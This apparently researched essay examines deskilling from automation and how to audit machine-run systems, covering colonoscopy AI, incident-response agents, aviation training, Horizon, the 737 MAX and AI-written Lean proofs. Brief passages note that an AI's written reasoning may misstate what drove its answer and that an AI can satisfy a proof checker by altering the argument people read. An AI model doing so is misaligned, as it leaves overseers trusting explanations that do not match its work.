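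In late 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In examinations done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 examinations and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

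With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was also below the rate before AI arrived, though the difference could be chance. Across all examinations after AI arrived, the rate was 24%. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so something other than lost skill may have changed.

One possible explanation is that the mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist, thought in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that other differences probably remained. Zhou also noted that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what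 they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors found polyps of that size in more examinations while they had AI, and afterwards did about as well as before, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. However, the margin of error for the experienced group is wide enough to include a fall of about five percentage points, not much less than the fall seen in Poland.

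Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that training with AI improved the later work of six endoscopists. In Japan, Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years in examinations without AI, although doctors might have improved anyway. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a comment on the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that the software may distract them with trivial growths. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that does not include the Norwegian trial, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing.

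The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. Doctors with decades of experience also seem unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas within three months, when they still did nearly half their examinations unaided. If the fall was real, inattention seems a likelier cause, and more practice may do little to correct it. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that people who get used to assistance become less focused without it.

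### Recovering by hand in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro

Manual fallback means running a system by hand, or with simpler tools, when its automation fails. Ukrainian grid operators did this on 23 December 2015, after a cyberattack cut off about 225,000 customers and disabled much of the remote control equipment. Crews went to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. Kim Zetter reported in WIRED that more than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working and staff were operating breakers manually.

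The Ukrainian crews' skill would have been useless if the breakers had worked only by remote control. Zetter reported that, according to experts, many American grid control systems had no manual backup and might take longer to recover. The Ukrainian companies also had enough people to send out. An operator that automates its substations and then dismisses the crews may have nobody left to use the hand controls.

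In March 2019, a cyberattack disabled computers across the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, forcing staff to work by hand. Its smelters kept going with more manual work than usual, but the business that presses aluminium into shapes had more trouble. The BBC reported that long-retired workers came back to help colleagues run some lines the old way, while many other lines had to stop. After a week, the company said most of that business was running at 70% to 80% of normal output, but the unit that makes building products was still almost at a standstill.

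Like the Stinger line, Norsk Hydro could call on people who remembered the old way of working. Its recovery is therefore weak evidence of how a company would manage if none of its staff had ever run the plant by hand.

### AI and computer incidents

Engineers at large software services take turns being on call, and if the service fails at night, an alarm wakes one of them to find the cause and restore service. AI now does much of this work. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. In less than 14 minutes, an AI agent had diagnosed the problem as far as it could and recommended what to do next. The engineer read its findings and typed one sentence. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that agents are also starting to direct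 the response to incidents.

Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, applied Bainbridge's argument to incident response. Engineers safely learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. If AI handles those, engineers will have had less practice when an incident occurs that the AI cannot solve. Kalache predicts that the average time to resolve an incident will fall, while complex incidents will take much longer.

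The article gives no measurements to support this prediction. Kalache works for Rootly, an incident-management company that has partnered with Uptime Labs to offer simulated incidents, which the article recommends as a remedy. SigNoz, which sells monitoring software, had already warned of "never-skilling," the risk that junior engineers never develop the skill.

The prediction is still worth testing, because a company could easily miss it coming true. Suppose an invented company has 100 incidents a month.

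| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 95 routine incidents | 1 hour each | 15 minutes each |
| 5 hard incidents | 6 hours each | 9 hours each |
| Average | 75 minutes | 41 minutes |

The average time per incident nearly halves, even though each hard incident takes 50% longer. If six engineers share the work, each now handles fewer than one incident a month, down from about 17. A company that reports hard incidents separately would see that they take longer, but they are so rare that it might need a year or more of data to be sure.

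The company in this example might reasonably choose AI anyway, since its total time spent in incidents falls from 125 hours a month to 69. Boris Tane argues that agents should respond to every alarm first and wake a person only for something they can't work out, and he has started a company based on this idea. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies that AI agents are themselves extremely complex software, perhaps the most complex ever built. An agent can therefore cause incidents as well as resolve them. The best choice depends on how much worse a long failure is than many short ones, which will differ between a shopping site and a hospital.

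Engineers may lose awareness of a system before they lose skill. Great Circle (2026) gives the example of an engineer who misses a discrepancy in a service because AI did the previous week's troubleshooting. The engineer would have noticed it after doing that work themselves. This loss could happen within days, even if the engineer's general ability is unchanged.

It also becomes harder to tell when the AI is wrong. Beth Adele Long, who advises companies on incidents, says in Salter (2026), *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, that bad AI predictions harm people's performance much more than good ones improve it. Suppose good advice raises an engineer's chance of finding the cause by 10 percentage points and bad advice lowers it by 40. The advice would have to be right four times in five for the engineer to do as well on average as without it.

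Long therefore favours letting AI read data during an incident but not change anything. Kiro's agent comes close to this, since 96.9% of its actions only read data. Read-only access protects the system from an agent's mistakes but doesn't preserve the engineer's skill, because the agent does the diagnosis and the engineer only makes the decision. Diagnosis is the kind of work pilots found hardest after years of automation.

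On some teams, the engineer may know very little about the code. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Nawaz Dhandala, whose company makes such tools, says he would now let an agent take the on-call shift. In the arrangement he describes, the agent writes a fix and then wakes a person to approve it. His company's 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it. Like the programmers who learned less when AI wrote their code, they are poorly placed to judge a fix when woken at night.

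### Running the system by hand on a schedule

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, though performance is worse during that time. If the invented company's engineers handled one in ten routine incidents without AI, each engineer would get about three every two months, and this would add roughly seven hours of incident time a month in total.

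In medicine, practising without AI can harm patients. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, a clinic that switched AI off for one patient in ten would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per thousand. That may be too much harm to accept when nobody has demonstrated a benefit. Doctors at the Polish centres did far more than one in ten examinations without AI, and they may have got worse anyway.

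The case is stronger where people would otherwise get no practice. The 1971 experiment suggests that four months is too long to leave thinking skills unused, but it doesn't show how often people need to practice.

Whether manual practice maintains a skill depends on which aids the operator turns off. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but left the flight director on to show them how to steer. Casner and colleagues concluded that this probably isn't enough to maintain instrument-reading skills. An engineer who types in commands suggested by an AI is practising even less. In a useful practice session, the engineer has to work out what is wrong before seeing the AI's answer.

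### Simulators

Some failures are too rare or dangerous to practise on the real system. Kalache notes that modern turbine engines shut down in flight less than once per 100,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies a twin-engined aircraft for 18,000 hours has about a 70% chance of never experiencing an engine shutdown.

Simulators need not be expensive. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that simple pictures were enough to teach some kinds of fault. Learning fast, accurate reactions takes a realistic simulator, which for an airliner costs millions of dollars. If operators can recognise a fault only from how readings change, the simulator has to show those changes.

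No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Simulator training doesn't always carry over, even when the fault is familiar. Airline pilots train for engine failures in simulators, but Kalache describes TransAsia Airways Flight 235, which lost power from one engine soon after take-off. It could have flown on the other, but the crew misidentified the problem and the aircraft crashed 117 seconds after the first warning.

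The simulation that Rootly and Uptime Labs offer puts an engineer in charge of handling a failure at an imaginary online shop, with AI playing colleagues who want answers. This is probably good practice in coordinating people under pressure. But it teaches engineers little about their own company's systems, which Kalache feared they would lose touch with. To learn about those, they need to practise on a copy with something broken in it. When an employer complained that a programming school's graduates had too little troubleshooting experience, Kalache similarly gave students there broken systems to diagnose and repair.

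A simulator session is a formality if the trainee already knows the fault or the instructor records only attendance. A useful record would include whether the trainee found the cause, how long it took, and which wrong explanations they considered first.

### Surprise drills

A drill can be almost worthless as a test if people know in advance what will go wrong. In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams tested airline pilots on emergencies they had all trained for, such as stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the same form as in training, but many were slow or did the wrong thing when the emergencies came unexpectedly.

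The later 747 study supports the same conclusion. Seven of the 16 pilots said their regular training at least sometimes included practice in handling puzzling instrument readings, yet they did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures. This is the best warning here against drills done as a formality, because the pilots took part sincerely and apparently gained no advantage.

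Surprise drills disrupt other work more than planned ones do, and a drill on a live system can cause the failure it was meant to rehearse. Bainbridge also warned against making the automation fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. One compromise is to announce the month of a drill but keep the day and the fault secret. Using a simulator or a copy of the system avoids most of the danger.

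Software companies already rehearse failures on "game days", and some deliberately break parts of their own systems. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) recommends more of both as AI takes over routine incidents, but gives no figures on how well they work. A company can collect its own figures by testing the same people some months later on a similar but unfamiliar fault.

It should be possible to fail a drill. If every team passes every drill, the faults are probably too easy or someone has revealed them beforehand. A manual fallback drill should continue until the team is running the service by hand, because a team that stops after reading out the plan won't discover that a breaker is stuck or that the only printed instructions are ten years old.

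### Aviation's rules on hand-flying

Aviation has made some of this practice compulsory. Under US rules, an airline captain must pass a proficiency check or complete simulator training every six months. Since 2019 airlines have also had to train pilots to fly departures and arrivals by hand, and to fly by hand when the airspeed readings are unreliable, the failure that brought 15 of the 16 pilots close to a stall. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets these rules, has since 2013 encouraged but not required airlines to let pilots hand-fly on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable.

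Airlines that train pilots in simulators pay for the simulator time and for the days when those pilots are not carrying passengers. Practicing hand-flying on ordinary flights costs almost nothing, but it adds to the crew's workload, so it is better suited to a quiet flight in good weather than to a busy approach in fog.

The evidence that the rules work is limited. The pilots in the 747 study struggled despite regular training, although they took part before the 2019 requirements. A rule can at least stop an airline from cancelling practice to save money, which is a danger when the benefit appears only in rare emergencies.

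Regulators also need to know what practice operators get. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Even an accurate count of hours would not have been enough, because time spent following the flight director counts as hand-flying even though the computer calculates most of what the pilot would otherwise have to work out.

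## Auditing a system that no one fully understands

An auditor nearly always knows a system less well than the people who built it or run it, and with a machine-run system those people may not fully understand it either. An audit can still find out a good deal if the auditor has five things:

- access to the system, its records and the people who work on it
- enough competence to recognise when something is wrong
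- independence from anyone who would lose by a bad result
- time to finish before somebody acts on the result
- power to get a problem corrected

An institution can lack any of these and still have an appointed reviewer and a signed approval on file, so nobody may notice the gap until something fails.

### The officer who reviewed the B61

When NNSA refurbished the B61 bomb, an Air Force officer was assigned to follow the work day to day. The officer met regularly with NNSA, the laboratories and the plants, and advised a committee on whether NNSA should move to the next stage. Air Force officials told GAO that this officer lacked the technical and managerial expertise to oversee the work. NNSA's testing departed substantially from the plan the Defense Department had approved, but the officer did not pass on serious concerns about it. The Air Force objected only when NNSA had done most of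 its tests and was preparing for full production.

The military could in principle still have stopped the work, because NNSA needed approval from the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the stockpile, before starting full production. But the council depended on others for reports on the tests, so its power was probably of little use without a competent officer.

Other reviewers did have the expertise. Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, was checking Los Alamos's design work. Some of the tests failed, and Livermore's reviewers and the Air Force recommended delaying production to run more tests. NNSA went ahead anyway to meet its schedule.

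In 2001 the laboratories and plants concluded that they would need until September 2008 to refurbish the first bomb. NNSA chose June 2006 instead and left no time to repeat physical tests, because it assumed they would succeed. The Air Force later required more tests, but NNSA did not expect to finish those until the end of 2009, about a year after it had finished refurbishing the bombs. Any fault the tests revealed would have been in bombs already back in the stockpile.

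GAO recommended that the Air Force and the Navy make sure such officers have the expertise and resources they need, and has since closed the recommendation as implemented.

### Boeing employees certifying the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people (Security Management, *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX*). The FAA had certified the aircraft as safe, but Boeing employees known as authorised representatives did some of the certification work on the agency's behalf. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) found that these employees had an inherent conflict of interest.

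Delegating the work to Boeing's engineers gives the FAA, at little expense, people who know the aircraft better than a regulator could and can see every document, but it sacrifices independence. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of the representatives said they felt "undue pressure" from management to decide in the company's interest, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. An outsider looking at a signature could not tell whether the representative who signed had felt that pressure.

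A regulator that delegates the work also gets less practice at it. In 2015 a Boeing employee wrote in an internal email that FAA officials at a presentation on the 737 MAX were "like dogs watching T.V." One remark from someone at the company under review is weak evidence about the FAA as a whole. The agency had technical experts who raised safety concerns, but the committee found that FAA managers rejected those concerns under Boeing's influence.

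The committee also found that Boeing had concealed crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. It criticised the company's assumptions about MCAS, the software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down before both crashes. The committee's majority staff wrote the final report, so the minority party may not have agreed with every criticism. If the findings are right, hiring more experts would not have been enough, because the FAA needed Boeing to disclose the problem and needed to listen to the experts it already had.

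### Horizon and the presumption that computers are right

In 1999 Britain's Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, whose faults could make a local branch appear short of money. The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, who run these branches, for the missing sums and secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

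A change in the law made the Horizon prosecutions much easier to win. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on computer evidence had to prove that the computer was operating properly. Computer Weekly explains that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that courts presume this unless there was explicit evidence otherwise. The Post Office had argued for the change, which took effect in 2000, the year the prosecutions began.

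The presumption is convenient in ordinary cases because it means an engineer doesn't have to testify about every till receipt. In the Horizon cases, however, it left the audit to the defendants, who were the people least able to do it. A sub-postmaster who said the computer was wrong needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that might have contained it, which made Horizon hard to challenge from outside.

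In January 2025 the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked lawyers and computer experts for their views on the presumption. The government's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* acknowledged that the wrongful convictions had highlighted the presumption's limitations. The request for views has closed, but the government does not appear to have changed the rule yet. Without waiting for the law to change, other institutions that use a machine's records against someone can disclose the machine's known faults and let that person's expert examine the logs.

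### Systems that nobody understood before AI

Some engineers would object that people have depended for decades on human-built systems too large for anyone to understand. Even Woodruff (2026), who is worried about AI-written code, makes this point in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* about a series of outages in November 2026. The longest was at Microsoft 365, which provides email and other office software.

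The Microsoft 365 outage began on 12 November and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The cause was a defect in the gateway servers, through which users reach their email. Microsoft had introduced the defect in a July update, and it had done no harm for more than three months.

Microsoft (2026) explains in its final report that three ordinary events then coincided: some servers were out of use for planned maintenance, traffic from the Teams chat service moved to the email gateways, and North American use reached its daily peak. The gateways should have coped with all three, but because of the defect, the extra load made some servers stop responding. The service automatically moved their traffic to healthy servers, which then stopped responding too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were out of action,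 according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*.

Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and Woodruff concedes that nobody can point to an outage caused by AI-written code. So the objection is partly right. If an auditor required someone to understand a whole system, Microsoft and almost every other large organisation would fail.

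But Microsoft's engineers could still work out what had happened. The change was months old, so they could not switch it off as they would have done with a recent one. They had to find the faulty behaviour inside a Windows process and write an update that restored the old behaviour. Three days after the outage began, the company gave its customers a preliminary account of the cause, in which it attributed the missing servers to an unrelated problem. In its final report five days later, it corrected this to planned maintenance.

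An auditor can reasonably ask that a team include people who understand the system's parts well enough to find a fault in a day, and who check their first explanation. This standard is much lower than complete understanding, but a team can still fail to meet it. If the engineers have never read most of their code because AI writes it faster than anyone can read it, there may be nobody who knows where to start looking. They could ask an AI to investigate, and it would often succeed, but they would need a way to judge its answer.

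Woodruff also cites a tracker that lists 63 major outages at four cloud companies since 2020, most of which began with a change someone made. An auditor with little time should therefore probably look at changes first, though looking only at the previous week's changes would not have helped at Microsoft.

### Testing against a specification

The most familiar way to check a system is to write down what it should do and test whether it does so in a range of cases. Microsoft had done this, and the July update passed its load tests. But Constantin reports that the tests concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect is worse on newer machines with more cores. An auditor who didn't understand the code could still have asked which machines the tests used, though the question is easy to think of afterwards.

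The specification can also be wrong. It may include a requirement that no longer matters, as the B61's did. Omitting a requirement that matters is worse, because the system can then pass every test without meeting it.

A little arithmetic helps to show how much a clean set of results is worth. Suppose an auditor picks *n* cases at random from a system's real work and finds no errors. The auditor can then be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*, because if it were exactly 3/*n*, the chance of *n* correct results in a row would be

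(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ 5%

After 1,000 correct results, the error rate is probably below 0.3%. A system that makes 100,000 decisions a day could still get nearly 300 wrong each day. To conclude that it probably makes fewer than 3 errors a day, the auditor would need 100,000 correct results.

The calculation also assumes that next month's cases will be like last month's. Microsoft's gateways handled email around the world for three months without triggering the defect, a far longer trial than any auditor could arrange, but the conditions of 12 November did not occur during that time.

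### Comparing independent systems

When nobody knows the right answer, an auditor can give the same cases to a second system and investigate every disagreement, as teams do when they run old and new software side by side. Suppose each system is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about one case in a million, so agreement between them is strong evidence that the answer is right.

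Different systems often make related errors. Two programs written from the same mistaken specification will give the same wrong answer, and two AI models trained on much the same data may do so too. If two systems were each wrong in one case in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about one case in a million. If half of each system's errors came from a shared cause, both would be wrong in about one case in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. An auditor should therefore ask what the two systems have in common, including who wrote their specifications and what data their builders used.

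Livermore's review of the B61 was this kind of comparison between groups of people. Livermore's staff could judge another laboratory's design partly because they designed weapons themselves. Similarly, a power company that wants an independent check on its control software needs someone outside the supplier who can still build such software.

### Tracing decisions from start to finish

An auditor can also choose some of a system's past decisions and trace each one from its inputs, through the rules or calculations, to its result. Because the cases are real, this can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. But a random sample is a poor way to find rare faults. The table gives the chance that a sample includes at least one wrong decision when the system has made 100,000 decisions.

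| Wrong decisions among 100,000 | Sample of 30 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 9% | 60% |
| 300 | 9% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The auditor would have to trace about 9,500 decisions to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 30 wrong ones. The auditor must also recognise the error, so these figures overstate the chance of finding one.

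Auditors benefit from choosing some cases deliberately, such as those that people complained about or that staff later reversed. Sub-postmasters who disputed their shortfalls gave the Post Office such cases. An independent auditor would probably have learned more by tracing a few of the disputed sums back through the transactions than by checking hundreds of branches whose accounts balanced. A random sample is still useful for finding out how common errors are, which can't be estimated from complaints.

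When an AI model makes a decision, an auditor can trace the inputs and outputs but has more trouble tracing what happened in between. Researchers can explain some of a model's internal workings but cannot yet fully explain how it reaches its decisions. Many models also write out their reasoning, which often helps, but the written reasoning may leave out or misstate what determined the answer.

### What a computer-checked proof establishes

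Formal verification gives much stronger assurance than testing, because a proof covers every case its statement describes. A person or an AI writes the statement and the argument for it in an exact language. A program called a proof checker then checks whether each step follows from the ones before. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone finds it convincing.

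The difficult part is choosing which statement to prove. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and proves that its output is always in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list also satisfies that statement, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. The engineer also needed to prove that the output contains the same numbers as the input. The proof checker would not have detected the omission, because it has no information about the program's purpose beyond the statement it was given.

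Another weakness of a proof about machinery is that it depends on assumptions about the world. An engineer might prove that a controller always keeps a tank's water level below the rim, provided the level sensor is accurate, but somebody still has to check the sensor.

### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

In October 2026, the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science, got a checked proof that people did not yet understand. The conjecture is, roughly, that it can be extremely hard to satisfy many constraints at once, even if a poor approximation will do (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026).

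More exactly, the conjecture is about networks in which every point must have one of a fixed set of colours. Each line joins two points, and once one of them has its colour, only one colour at the other end will satisfy the line. Checking whether every line can be satisfied is easy, because choosing one point's colour settles its neighbours' colours, then their neighbours', and so on. The conjecture deals with networks where satisfying every line may be impossible. It states that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network where at least 99% of the lines can be satisfied from one where no more than 1% can. (For NP-hard problems, almost no one expects to find a method that is always fast.) With enough colours, the same must be true for 99.9% and 0.1%, and so on for every smaller fraction.

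On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of a conjecture, along with a Lean-checked version. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the release the next day in a blog post, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Apparently no human had yet understood this proof, or almost any of the others released with it. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years towards proving the same conjecture. Her first impression was that the paper was too badly written for anyone to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results did not rule out using that work, and its central construction struck her as "alien craziness".

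So people knew that the conjecture was true before almost anyone could say why. These were reactions from the first day, and experts may well come to understand the proof. But verified software could go without being understood for much longer, since companies have little commercial reason to pay people to study it. As with Naur's dead programs, this would become a problem when the requirements changed. The company would then need a new statement, a new proof, and people who could tell whether the new statement was right.

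The conjecture also shows how small a mistake in a statement can be. It has to hold for *every* fraction, however small. A formal statement with "for some fraction" instead would be a much weaker result, but it would look almost the same, and Lean would still accept a correct proof of it. Only someone who knows what the conjecture means would notice the wrong word.

Checked code does not always match the paper it comes with. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, examines OpenAI's release of 722 papers. It counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, it reports, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a lesser result from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered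 the main theorems, so this was not deception, but a reader who knew only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did. Xena advises testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet done so systematically for this release.

The written argument may differ from the checked one even if the theorem is stated correctly. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, and reports that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI asked to produce a proof that Lean will accept can succeed by changing the argument. The theorem is still proved if its formal statement is faithful, but Lean has not checked the explanation that people read.

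Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate all ordinary mathematical writing into formal language, because the writing can be ambiguous. This result concerns all possible texts and does not prevent a person from carefully checking one particular statement.

An auditor who receives a verified program can therefore divide the work. The proof checker can deal with the argument, which may be far too long for anyone to read. The auditor should make sure that the proof contains no steps marked as unfinished and no extra assumptions, and then read the statement and every definition it uses. This is usually a much smaller job than reading the program, but it requires someone who knows what the program is for. (The proof checker is also software and can contain mistakes. Lean had a bug of this kind in 2026, so for something very important it would be sensible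 to use a second proof checker.)

### AI that explains or checks other AI

Auditors are increasingly likely to use AI for the parts of a system they cannot read themselves. Moshkovitz did this with the Unique Games paper when she asked OpenAI's model Astra for a reasonable statement of what one component of the proof achieved. Astra assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. Someone new to the subject could have asked the same question but would have been much less able to judge the answer, or to know that the question was the right one to ask.

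An explanation can sound right and still be wrong. The auditor can test it by using it to predict what the system will do in an untried case, and then trying that case. Suppose an AI explains that a benefits system rejects claims with a missing employer number. The auditor can submit one claim that lacks only the number, and another that has the number but contains a different defect. If the system rejects the first and accepts the second, the explanation is consistent with the results of this test. If it rejects both, the explanation omits at least one rule.

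AI can also look for faults directly, and people can measure how well it does this by planting some first. Suppose an auditor plants 20 faults in a copy of a program, and an AI checker finds 16 of them along with 40 genuine ones. If it finds genuine faults as often as planted ones, those 40 are about 80% of the total, and roughly 10 remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because invented faults tend to be more obvious than those that have gone unnoticed in ordinary use. Even so, this estimate is more informative than a checker's assurance that the program is sound.

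A model that checks a system built by the same company may share that system's blind spots. Using a different supplier's model should help, though the two may still not be fully independent. A person should also work through by hand some of the faults that each checker finds, partly to test the checker and partly to stay in practice.

### Who audits AI now

AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026)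 describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements greatly improve access, but evaluators may come to trust their hosts before seeing the evidence, as the Glasgow physicists did in Moscow. The evaluators' main power is to publish. A critical report can embarrass a company, and one might have changed the outcome at Boeing, but it does not by itself stop a release.

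The evaluators examine AI developers and may never see the power company or benefits office that uses a developer's model. So an institution that relies on a model has to arrange an audit of what the model does in its own system.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline puts into practice voluntary commitments the companies made in September. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, each auditor may have to agree with its client on what counts as passing. Each company will also hire its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts, so it will matter how easily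 a company can dismiss an auditor who finds problems.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems for uses it classes as high-risk, which include safety components in electricity and water supply. Under Article 14, these systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

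These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Even then, the supplier of a system for critical infrastructure will generally assess its own compliance with the design rules. The Act also largely lets employers decide how to show that the person at the controls is competent, and a training certificate will be much easier to produce than a record of faults that the person has found.

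## Training successors and paying for expertise that is seldom used

The people who can audit a machine-run system, or take it over when it fails, will eventually retire. Most employers have never had to plan how to train successors, because the beginners they hired for routine work learned by doing it. AI now does much of that work well, so a company that wants experts in ten years may have to pay for their training as a separate expense.

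### How routine work trains experts

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) gives the example of investment banking. Banks pay junior bankers to do fairly standard tasks, such as filling in financial models and checking documents. The job also trains them, because they see how senior bankers choose between models and notice figures that look wrong. Once software does the standard tasks for less, a bank that still hired junior bankers would be paying only for their training.

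Other employers also get much of the benefit of training. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues, which found that younger software engineers at a large American company got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues. They later wrote better code, and other companies were more likely to hire them away. An employer that stops training people therefore keeps all the savings but bears only part of the loss. Its rivals find fewer trained people to hire, and if it runs a power grid, its customers may suffer too.

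The loss also comes late. Suppose a company has 12 experts, who each train for six years and then stay for another 12. It hires one trainee a year, so it always has six trainees. It then buys an AI system that does the trainees' work, and hires nobody for four years. It saves money from the first year, and for six years it has as many experts as before. Over the next four years nobody qualifies and four experts leave, so it has eight. If it resumed hiring one trainee a year after the four-year gap, it will not have a ninth expert until year 19. The manager who stopped the hiring may well have left before anyone notices a shortage.

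Some routine work teaches beginners very little, and a company can automate that work without harming its training. Before automating a task, the company could ask experienced staff what they learned from doing it, though they may not be able to say.

### Junior hiring since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence that employers are hiring fewer beginners comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used its records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. They updated the results in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of people aged 22 to 25 working in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the less exposed ones grew by about 10%. Employment in the more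 exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. In the July 2025 data, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employers seem mainly to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

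Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 of about 281,000 American firms had done. From early 2023, junior employment at the adopters fell relative to other firms, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower. Senior employment continued on its earlier trend. They found no evidence that junior staff at the adopters were more sensitive to rising interest rates, an obvious alternative explanation for the fall.

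However, junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, and point out that the fall could be temporary if those firms overestimated AI. AI has improved so much since then that a full recovery now seems less likely.

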